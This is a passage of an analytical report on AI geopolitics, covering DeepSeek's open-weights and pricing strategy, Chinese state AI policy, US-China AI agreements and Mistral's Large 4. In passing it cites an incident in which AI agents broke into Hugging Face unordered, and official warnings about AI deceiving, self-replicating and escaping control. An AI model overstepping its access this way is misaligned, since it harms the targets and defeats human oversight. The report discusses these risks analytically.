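Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, makes the counterweight argument much more directly than Liang does. He published a post on his personal blog on 13 September 2026, after DeepSeek released its V4.1-Flash model. In ChinaTalk's translation, he imagines two extreme futures. One is communism, in which AI greatly raises living standards. The other resembles *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city dominated by corporations. In that future, a tiny minority has the most advanced AI while everyone else makes do with feeble versions.

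Liu asks readers to guess what would happen if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. He trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to supply it openly and cheaply, and says that Anthropic getting AGI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He says this is why he chose DeepSeek and has stayed there.

Liu also has a reason to keep working that has little to do with a balance of power. He writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model's calculations run fast on a chip, and he expects AI to write them as well as he can within six months to a year. If he slacked off or sabotaged the work, he argues, other companies' models would still improve and end his career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he writes. Liang, by contrast, told investors that his researchers rarely work overtime.

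Liu is probably right that one person's resignation would change little. But DeepSeek's progress helps convince other developers that they cannot slow down. His argument also starts from the fact that he will lose his job whoever builds the model, which explains why he carries on but doesn't show that the race is good for anyone else.

The post is one employee's view. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek had neither commented in support of Liu nor asked him to remove the post, which was still online on 18 September. Comments on the Chinese platforms Zhihu and Xiaohongshu were overwhelmingly supportive. Some praised DeepSeek's inclusive vision, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist" or dismissed the warnings of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as alarmism. The state-owned outlet Yicai was among those that covered the post sympathetically. ChinaTalk called the comparison with Hitler abhorrent,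 but suggested that Liu saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. The Chinese reaction shows that the argument is popular among Chinese technologists, but not that it guides what DeepSeek does.

Liu and Liang both support open models but disagree about the danger. Liu thinks an American company could permanently hold the best AI. If so, open models protect the public only if they include the most capable ones. Liang told investors that DeepSeek's strongest model would *probably* be open, which is enough for a business strategy but too weak a commitment for Liu's argument.

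### How the strategy works

DeepSeek chooses very few research problems. Liang calls these the main line towards AGI. This line has run from language models to models that reason in steps, and then to agents that carry out tasks. He hopes continual learning will come next. He leaves out video generation, although he considers it a good business. He tries to keep assigned work below half of employees' time so that they can explore their own ideas, and he says this exploration needs few chips. In May, about half of the core researchers were labelling training data because DeepSeek could not afford enough high-quality labels.

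The company then designs its models to need less compute for each answer. This lowers the cost of serving customers and lets DeepSeek train a larger model with the same chips. Followers can save further by building on the leaders' work, for example through distillation, which means training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Liang thinks large companies have less reason to economize because they can add more hardware, and start-ups have less reason because lower costs may lead them to charge less.

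DeepSeek released the weights of V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, under the MIT licence, which lets others download, run and modify it, according to International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?*. Liang said the published models are the same ones DeepSeek uses in its own service. He also said he would help competitors such as Alibaba and Moonshot reproduce the results.

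Companies that run the weights on their own machines pay DeepSeek nothing. It earns money from customers whose software sends requests to models on DeepSeek's computers through its application programming interface (API). Liang sets the price so that a new server pays for itself in ten months. A server that lasts five years would then bring in the sixfold return he mentioned to investors, and one that lasts three years would bring in 3.6 times its cost. He believes he could double the price and lose few customers, but says his staff cheered when he cut the price of one model by three quarters.

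The open weights limit how far DeepSeek could raise its prices, because any company that can run the model for less than DeepSeek charges can undercut it. Liang thinks that even Alibaba or Tencent would face costs several times higher than his, so outside hosts cannot make a profit while DeepSeek charges about six times its own cost. If he wanted a hundredfold return, he said, a host with twenty times his costs could take the business. He therefore sees no conflict between openness and profit, provided that DeepSeek stays efficient and limits its markup. But other companies can study the same weights, and as they become more efficient, DeepSeek will have to accept a smaller markup.

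DeepSeek charges far less than its American competitors. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* that V4.1-Flash-1017 costs $0.59 per million output tokens, or $1.19 at peak hours, compared with $20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash-1017 beat both on a software benchmark. International Business Times is more cautious about such comparisons, since analysts noted that DeepSeek had compared its V4-Pro model with older American models, and V4-Pro still trailed on difficult questions in science and other expert fields.

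The last part of the strategy is moving to Chinese chips. Nvidia's hardware is hard to replace partly because so much software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Liang expects DeepSeek to overcome this with TileLang, a higher-level language in which engineers can write code for different chips, and with AI that helps them rewrite the rest. He thought that within a year people would accept that the software problem was solved. The Taiwanese financial site cnyes reports that on 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 on Huawei's chips.

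Supply is the harder problem, and DeepSeek's independence from American hardware is still mostly a plan. Liang said that four of Huawei's new chips do the work of one Nvidia GB300, and that Huawei is two years behind. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 chips, a twelfth of what he thought he would need to train a model on the American scale. He expected most of the machines he bought in the following months to come from Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he also said DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips", and so needed Huawei's less than its larger competitors did.

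### What outside money changes

Liang once said that DeepSeek would not raise funds, go public or commercialize. Its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. According to Sinocism's text, the company was valued at about 367.5 billion yuan before the investment. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. He told investors that the round had greatly reduced his biggest risk, losing staff, because employees now held valuable share options.

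The pause after the leak did not last. In the autumn DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan at a reported valuation of 607.8 billion yuan, including the new money, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026). The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reports an implied valuation of $86 billion and preparations for a possible stock market listing in 2027.

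This money relieves the shortage that Liang complained about, at least where there are chips to buy. According to reports cited in OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, the largest share will go into DeepSeek's own gigawatt-scale data centres, and some of the rest into buying chips in bulk and developing a chip to run its models. In May, Liang had hoped to avoid designing chips, and compared DeepSeek to a power company that has no need to build its own generators, but a few months later he was apparently preparing to design them. The company badly needs the capacity, since in November it limited free users' conversations and daily use so that it could serve paying customers.

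Investors may eventually want more than a sixfold return. Liang reasons that openness gets in the way only when a company seeks much higher profits, so shareholder pressure for such profits would directly affect the decision to publish weights. He can resist that pressure for now. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that the first round secured Liang's control, and even after the second he held 67.4 per cent. If his votes match his stake, he has just over the two-thirds that Chinese company law requires to change a company's articles.

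The objection that Sutskever and Brockman raised about Musk in 2017 therefore applies to DeepSeek, because it too depends on one man's restraint. Liang says he governs by consensus and can only push through what his colleagues already want. That may be true, but his shareholding would allow him to stop governing that way. The models DeepSeek has already published are a better protection, because he cannot take them back.

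### Whether open weights disperse power

Organizations that have downloaded a DeepSeek model can run it without paying DeepSeek or needing its permission, but they need enough hardware. At one byte for each of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, the weights alone would take up 1,600 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Storing the weights at half that precision would halve the number of chips. A university, a hospital group or a small government could afford this hardware, but hardly any household could.

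So open weights mostly spread power among institutions. This still matters, because running a model takes tens of chips while training a comparable one takes thousands, and people can choose between several companies that offer the same model. They have less choice if, as Liang claims, nobody else can run DeepSeek's models as cheaply as DeepSeek. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, DeepSeek's accounted for 53.5 per cent of the tokens used by the ten most popular models in the third week of November, according to OhmyNews. OpenRouter's users are probably more sensitive to price than most, but so far openness has not prevented much of the demand from concentrating on one developer's models.

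If influence depends on how many copies of an AI system someone can run, releasing a free model most benefits the largest owners of compute, most of whom are American. They can also study DeepSeek's methods and apply them with more chips. Open weights give everyone, including weak countries and small firms, a minimum level of capability, but they may not narrow the gap with the leader and could even widen it. A country with a competent open model would be much better placed to write software or run hospitals than one without, but it might still be helpless against a superintelligence.

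DeepSeek may also stop opening its models if it takes the lead. In a discussion among Chinese researchers translated by ChinaTalk, Li Hang endorsed the view that the best company will never open its models, while the third- and fourth-best might, to gain an advantage over those ahead. Meta's retreat from openness shows how quickly a company can change course. Liang says DeepSeek publishes out of conviction and that closing its models would bring it no clear benefit. His conviction seems real, but while DeepSeek is behind, nobody can test whether it would keep its models open as the leader.

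Even if open weights prevent a monopoly, they create another danger. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to remove its refusals, and DeepSeek can neither monitor how that person uses it nor withdraw it. A company that keeps its model closed can at least suspend a user's account. According to cnyes, Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese AI company 01.AI, puts Anthropic's lead over Chinese open models at six months. If he is right and Chinese developers keep publishing their models, American laboratories that restrict a dangerous capability delay unrestricted access to a similar one by about six months.

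Defenders can use that half-year, and then the open models themselves, to repair weak software. Both help much less against biological weapons, and the same is true of Zuckerberg's version of this argument. Another participant in the discussion that ChinaTalk translated argued that many technologies can be misused, including biotechnology, and that society needs ways to stop whoever abuses them. The controls on physical materials that Zuckerberg favours would be one way, and governments could enforce them more easily than rules about a model file that thousands of people have already copied.

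For both misuse and loss of control, the case for open weights depends on how capable the models are. When a model is useful but could not contribute much to a catastrophe, publishing its weights probably spreads power with little added risk. As models approach superintelligence, the benefit of preventing a monopoly grows, but so does the damage that any one holder could do. Liang did not tell investors at what point, if any, he would stop publishing. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours.

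DeepSeek's relationship with the Chinese state also complicates its role as a counterweight. Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". Yet the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put in 1 billion yuan, about 2 per cent of the first round, and the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom joined in the autumn. Liang may have meant that DeepSeek gets no subsidies. His ties with officials began earlier. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reported that he was invited to give his opinions on government policy at a symposium in January 2025.

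None of these is a controlling stake, but the state doesn't need one to influence a company in its jurisdiction. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and its regulators decide what public AI services may output. Even Liu, while describing a future in which AI frees everyone from want, broke off because he was worried about the censors.

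A foreign company that sends its data to DeepSeek's API has to take these laws into account. A company that runs the weights on its own computers has much less to fear, because its requests never reach China. It can also retrain the model to discuss subjects that DeepSeek taught it to avoid. In this respect, open weights disperse power away from Beijing as well as San Francisco. They offer less protection against faults or biases that users don't notice, because these stay in every copy. The Chinese government could also still prevent DeepSeek from publishing its next model.

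## China's government and its other developers on catching up as national policy

Liang says the Chinese state gives him nothing, but the state has its own reasons for wanting companies like his to catch up. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said countries should jointly oppose "placing one country's security over that of others", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). He was alluding to the American export controls on chips. His complaint resembles the counterweight argument, except that the rival that might keep the technology to itself is a country.

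In the same speech Xi said that AI should always be under human control. A commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), groups Xi's proposals under four headings: open development, safety, exchange between civilizations, and global governance. These headings are broad and involve little commitment, but other officials have been more specific about what they want from AI.

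### What Beijing wants AI for

The main economic programme is "AI Plus", which the State Council, China's cabinet, launched in August 2025. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. The State Council wants more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to have AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These are adoption targets, which China could meet with models well behind the frontier.

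Being behind matters more in military uses of AI than in civilian ones. A hospital may hardly notice that its model is six months behind the best one, but an army might if its opponent has the best one. In an April 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, pointed to the use of AI for intelligence, target recognition and decision support in the war with Iran, according to Trivium China (2026). In September he wrote in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the national internet regulator, that the war had shown that the more technologically advanced side has the advantage on the battlefield, according to an AFP report published by Shorouk News.

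Chen also argued for self-sufficiency. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not allege that anyone had used either against China. In response, he urged China to master key technologies itself, including advanced chips. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the intelligence services, also called for less dependence on foreign technology in November.

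The aim of gaining influence abroad is easiest to find in scholars' work. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI while the competition is at an early stage. He expects open models and low prices to attract developers in poorer countries first. This is one academic's proposal, but state media already promote Chinese AI abroad. A China Media Group commentary in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa praised the latest models from Moonshot and DeepSeek, and Alibaba's promise to release the weights of its largest model, as part of a "China Opportunity 2.0".

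Beijing pursues all of these aims on the condition that the Party stays in charge. Chen listed the danger to China's political, institutional and ideological security first. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, gave the example of a fake video of Xi making an announcement. Puel (2026) writes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

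So Beijing wants a balance of power between countries but not within China. If both governments had superintelligence, America would have no monopoly, but Chinese citizens would still face a single holder at home. The balance premise is about the number of holders, but a second holder that answers to nobody helps the people it governs much less than it helps foreign governments.

### How the state helps its developers

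Beijing's largest direct investments go to chips. The third phase of its semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund started in 2025 with about 60 billion, and later bought a small stake in DeepSeek. Chip factories are expensive, so the ratio of nearly six to one somewhat exaggerates the difference in priority, but it fits Liang's view that China lacks compute more than it lacks talent.

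Local governments subsidize compute. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers that companies can spend on computing time. Later that year the Financial Times reported that provinces including Gansu and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips needed 30 to 50 per cent more power than Nvidia's for the same work. With the full discount, a data centre that switched from Nvidia's chips would still pay only 65 to 75 per cent of its old electricity bill.

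The government also guarantees domestic chip-makers some customers. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. This helps Huawei and its smaller competitors and should reduce the damage from future American controls, but for now it makes catching up harder. Liang considers Huawei's chips far weaker than Nvidia's best, and the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If the government cared only about reaching the frontier soon, it would let its laboratories buy every H200 they could.

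Promoting open models abroad requires little of the state, because the companies publish the weights anyway. But promoting them would be harder to reconcile with security if they became as dangerous as Chen says the American ones are. That may be why Beijing has reportedly considered restricting access to China's models.

Officials can also tell companies what to build. When Anthropic released Mythos, which finds security flaws automatically, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, the Wall Street Journal reported in Mint. In August Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.AI, claimed to have done so, though matching one capability doesn't mean matching the whole model. Beijing's reaction shows how a government that mostly wants wide adoption can be drawn into a race at the frontier because it doesn't want a rival to have a weapon it lacks.

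### Application or AGI

Many observers think China is running several races at once, mostly to apply AI. In her introduction to Di's essay, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that the United States is pursuing superintelligence, while China's leadership seems to prefer specific uses of AI. Huang Ping, a scholar in Hong Kong, argues in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question* that China is weak at original breakthroughs and strong at turning them into products. He therefore wants the state to create demand for applications instead of spending heavily on basic research. He thinks China should stay roughly level with the United States in the most urgent areas without trying to crush it.

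A country that truly wanted to be a counterweight would choose Huang's goal, which is cheaper than trying to win. Another scholar, Jiang Yuhao, doubts that being at the frontier is worth much at present. He argues that huge investment in AI, especially in America, has raised productivity in data centres and software companies but hardly anywhere else, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

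The opposite view, that China now seeks AGI, rests mostly on what companies say. Official texts are ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

The two views can be reconciled. The government's plans and adoption targets are about applying AI, but several leading companies say openly that they want AGI, and the state invests in some of them. If AGI is near, those companies will have been working towards it without Beijing having decided to make it a national goal. The AI Plus targets therefore don't show that Chinese developers will stay away from the frontier.

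### What Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba are building

Zhipu has the most explicit plan for recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. He called the effort the "Touch High Project" and also promised money for "extreme safety governance". By November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Zhipu hasn't shown that it can build such a model, but if it did, it would have the kind of system the monopoly premise depends on.

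Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs writes. Tencent has talked more about the obstacles to original research. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, who had moved to Tencent from OpenAI, said that Chinese teams can usually reproduce a method within months once someone proves it can work, but are much less willing to try long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether success is possible. In the same remarks, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he named chip production and software as the main material constraints, but he thought the shortage of people willing to take such risks mattered more.

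Alibaba has named superintelligence as its goal. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only the beginning and described three stages on the way to superintelligence. In the first, AI learns from human knowledge. In the second, which he thought the industry had reached, it uses tools and acts on people's behalf. In the third, it learns directly from the physical world, improves itself and surpasses people.

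Wu was speaking largely to companies that might rent Alibaba's computers, and superintelligence would increase demand for them. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. The original commitment averages about $18 billion a year, roughly a seventh of what Meta forecast for 2026. Chips are part of the problem. Lin Junyang, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the January summit that the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China.

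jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. As a description of what they say they want, this is wrong about Alibaba and doubtful about Zhipu. It is more convincing as a description of what they expect. A developer that thought its models would far surpass people within a few years would have to explain why it planned to give away the weights of the largest one, as Alibaba does. It would probably also say more about what happens if an American company gets there first. Liang expects AI to speed up AI research but no critical point, and that may be a common view in Chinese laboratories.

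A company that doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to fear that a rival will monopolize it, so the counterweight argument doesn't explain why that company is trying to catch up. It is probably competing for customers, scientific standing or the national interest. American developers who do expect superintelligence will still hurry when they see a Chinese laboratory building self-improving models.

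### Why Beijing rejected the call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. Two days later a spokesman for China's foreign ministry described American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead would endanger the world and that the United States should keep its chip controls, so the request for caution came to Chinese officials from someone who wanted to keep them behind. His company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint.

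The suspicion is reasonable, because if both countries slowed down while America kept most of the chips, China would be accepting a lasting disadvantage in return for a reduction in risk that it could not easily verify. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted by Digi24, thinks Beijing treats safety talks as dealings with an adversary and will never give up political security or control over data for an international agreement.

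A self-serving warning can still be true. Days earlier, Guangming Online had republished a Global Times story on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, Cowhig, 2026). State media were evidently willing to report the danger, but officials objected when an American executive proposed a remedy that would preserve an American lead.

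China's internet regulator also takes the danger seriously. In the 2025 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, it warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. It published the 2026 edition on the day of the "fearmongering" remark, adding that AI was increasingly able to act on people's behalf, interact with the physical world and deceive. But different parts of the government seem to worry about different things. Chen's article, which appeared in the regulator's journal the day before the 2026 edition, mentioned neither existential risk nor any need to slow down, according to Shorouk News.

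Gao Wen, who sits on the state's advisory committee for AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that China should not restrict it because of one fear or another. He would limit only systems that might exceed their designed parameters or change their own goals, according to Sia.ru, which cited the South China Morning Post and TASS. That exception could be large, since it might well cover a model that trains itself, as Zhipu hopes its next one will.

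Some engineers at Chinese laboratories regard existential risk as a problem for the leading developers. They told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that they still trailed the American companies by months or more and that an existential threat seemed distant. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers have less of a tradition of evaluating effects on society.

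Being behind protects a developer only until it catches up. If the gap is six months, a system that alarms an American laboratory in January will probably have a Chinese equivalent by July. Zhipu says it has already matched Mythos in finding security flaws, an ability Chen had called a serious danger to China. Engineers who wait for the leader to solve the problem are also relying on it to publish the solution, which a company worried about its lead may not do.

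Others have more confidence in the state than in the laboratories. Lily Kuo, in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. In an article translated in Cowhig's *2026: Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy* (2026), the Party theorist Wang Weiguang argues that since humanity can create AI, it will surely be able to control it. But making something does not guarantee control of it, as industrial accidents show. A blackout would also not stop copies of Chinese open models running in other countries.

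Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, is more worried. He told the World Peace Forum there in July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed, and that people must never forget their responsibility to control it, Sina reported.

### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

In mid-November 2026, a few days before Xi was due to meet Donald Trump, *Qiushi* published a much stronger warning. The article said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

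Readers disagree about how much weight to give the article. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", which need not involve machines that improve themselves ever faster. The article may express the journal's view without signalling a change in policy, and it didn't call for slowing down.

Much of the new article's substance was not new. The regulator had written in 2025 about AI competing with humanity for control, and in July Zhong Yan had used OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face to explain how a system might do great harm while single-mindedly pursuing a harmless goal. But Zhong Yan's commentary appeared on *Qiushi*'s website, while the new article appeared in the journal itself, which senior officials read for guidance. The new article's language also went further, from humanity losing control to humanity not surviving.

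The July commentary suggests how Beijing might be alarmed about AI and still develop it quickly. Zhong Yan blamed the Hugging Face incident partly on an American approach that leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. He concluded that China should on no account refuse to develop AI, but should govern it faster as it develops. By this reasoning, greater danger justifies more government control, which the Party favours anyway. The *Qiushi* article is therefore good evidence that loss of control is now an acceptable subject at high levels of the Party, but weak evidence that China would agree to slow down.

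### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments discussed AI at summits in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. Their accounts overlap but are not identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contains the September texts, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) contains both accounts of the November meeting.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
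|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: humans should always be involved in military decisions, and AI should not act autonomously in major military operations | Xinhua, the state news agency: Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

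Despite the difference in names, the September agreement covers AI in general, not specifically machines that far exceed human abilities. The American text says "Super Intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has ordered federal agencies to replace it. China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the new term, CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported, but it kept using the old one.

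Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Afterwards he described the understanding on military decisions in a television interview, but VOA noted that it did not appear in any written statement. Xinhua's version is vaguer, since "human control" could mean anything from a veto over each strike to general supervision of a programme. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment but one the White House put in writing.

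Trump also said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", without specifying them. At the summit in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Bessent said Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Neither government's account includes a limit on how capable models may become or how quickly developers may improve them.

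The incident channel is the most practical result. It could stop one government from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack. That is a real danger when AI agents can break into a company without anyone ordering them to, as they did at Hugging Face. Chinese rules already require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, so Beijing would probably learn of such an accident quickly. It would then have to decide whether to admit to Washington that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of its system.

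## Mistral, and proposals for countries outside the United States and China

The United States and China negotiated their AI agreements with each other, but most other countries depend on one or both for advanced models. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026. According to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, complained in Le Monde that nobody had asked Europeans for their opinion.

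### Dependence and exclusion

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries that cannot build frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is one of its 29 authors. If a country adopts foreign systems, the supplier can copy its data, hold back the best versions, worsen the terms of trade or cut off access. If it avoids them, its companies and armed forces fall behind those of countries that use them. Citizens cannot opt out of a tax office or health service that runs on foreign AI, whereas a private firm can at least change suppliers.

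Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to superintelligence, expects American companies to develop superintelligence in American data centres, after which the United States might produce 99 per cent of the world's output. That figure is a guess, but even a much smaller share would leave other countries with little influence.

Dependence and exclusion need different remedies. A hospital that loses its AI supplier can use a reasonable substitute that is several months behind the frontier, but a country facing a superintelligent rival needs protection that the rival cannot overcome or buy off.

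The hospital's cheapest remedy is an open model, probably from China. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that such models will remain available. They expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing open models as these approach the level at which governments see a threat to national security. The Chinese government has reportedly already considered such restrictions.

### Mistral as a European supplier

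Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Within a year the French government had singled out the company as its best hope and lobbied European Union policymakers on its behalf, according to The Japan Times' *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ sets sights on tech giants in U.S* (2024).

Mensch's opponents think Europe should let the United States and China pay for frontier models and concentrate on applications, as it did with the internet. Senior EU leaders backed that approach in September 2026, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. Mensch replies that the internet ran on open protocols that nobody owned, whereas the owner of a closed model decides what applications built on it can do, and can raise the model's price or retire it. He isn't against industrial AI, since manufacturing is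 Mistral's largest market, but he calls building it on foreign models a trap.

Mistral's leaders also talk about AGI and superintelligence. When Pope Leo XIV called in May 2026 for the world to "disarm" AI, Mensch answered that Europe needed its own capabilities as long as its adversaries threatened it. tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi* reports that he thinks Europe must develop and use superintelligence for its own security, and notes that Americans make the same argument about China. Lample said AGI or superintelligence would probably appear very soon and that Europe needed access to it. Access is a smaller demand than ownership, because a reliable contract with a foreign supplier would be enough.

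Mistral's spending suggests a more modest aim. Clubic's *Le patron de Mistral répond au pape* reports that Mensch thinks AI's most important uses are in research and the design of physical objects, and that he isn't trying to rival OpenAI's consumer assistants. Mistral has a five-year agreement with Airbus, helps BMW simulate crashes, and supplies vision models that detect faults in the output of chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. This is a sensible business for a European developer, but it doesn't require superintelligence.

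In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the South Korean company Samsung led the round and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it. The new investors together bought at most about a seventh of the company, so Samsung's part in the round poses little threat to Mistral's independence. The small amount raised is a bigger problem. At the rate of its 2026 capital budget, Meta would spend €3 billion in less than two weeks, though not all of that budget is for frontier models.

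Mistral trained its latest model, Large 4, on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France. It has raised €750 million for a 44-megawatt site with 13,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If the smaller cluster has the same number of chips per megawatt, it contains about 3,100. Liang Wenfeng thought DeepSeek would need 50,000 of these chips to train a model on the American scale. Mistral would have had about a sixteenth of that for Large 4, and will have a little over a quarter at the new site.

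### How Large 4 compares

Large 4 has about a trillion parameters. Mistral released a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. The preview scored 38 on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. That was the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China, but at least five Chinese open models scored higher, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 46, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The preview cost $1.13 per task at list price, compared with $0.13 for Xiaomi's model.

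The final version did better, at least on coding. These comparisons use Mistral's published results, Nolan's figure for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and an earlier cyber score for xAI's Grok 4.7 from Tom's Hardware.

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | Chinese open model | American closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents | 41% | GLM-5.3: 40% | Mythos 5.1: 60.9% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, on finding and repairing security flaws | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017: 57% | Grok 4.7: 56% |
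| Blind comparisons of code by human graders | – | Graders preferred Large 4 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56% of the time | Graders preferred Large 4 to Claude Opus 5.5 22% of the time |

Mistral's own chart puts two Chinese models above Large 4 for cybersecurity, although its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Fortune that Large 4 was the best open model in that field. The coding results are more impressive, especially from such a small cluster, and Mistral says the model needs 47 per cent fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on one coding index. According to its account of its methods, Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its general index, so the preview's 38 points are not comparable with scores on the current version.

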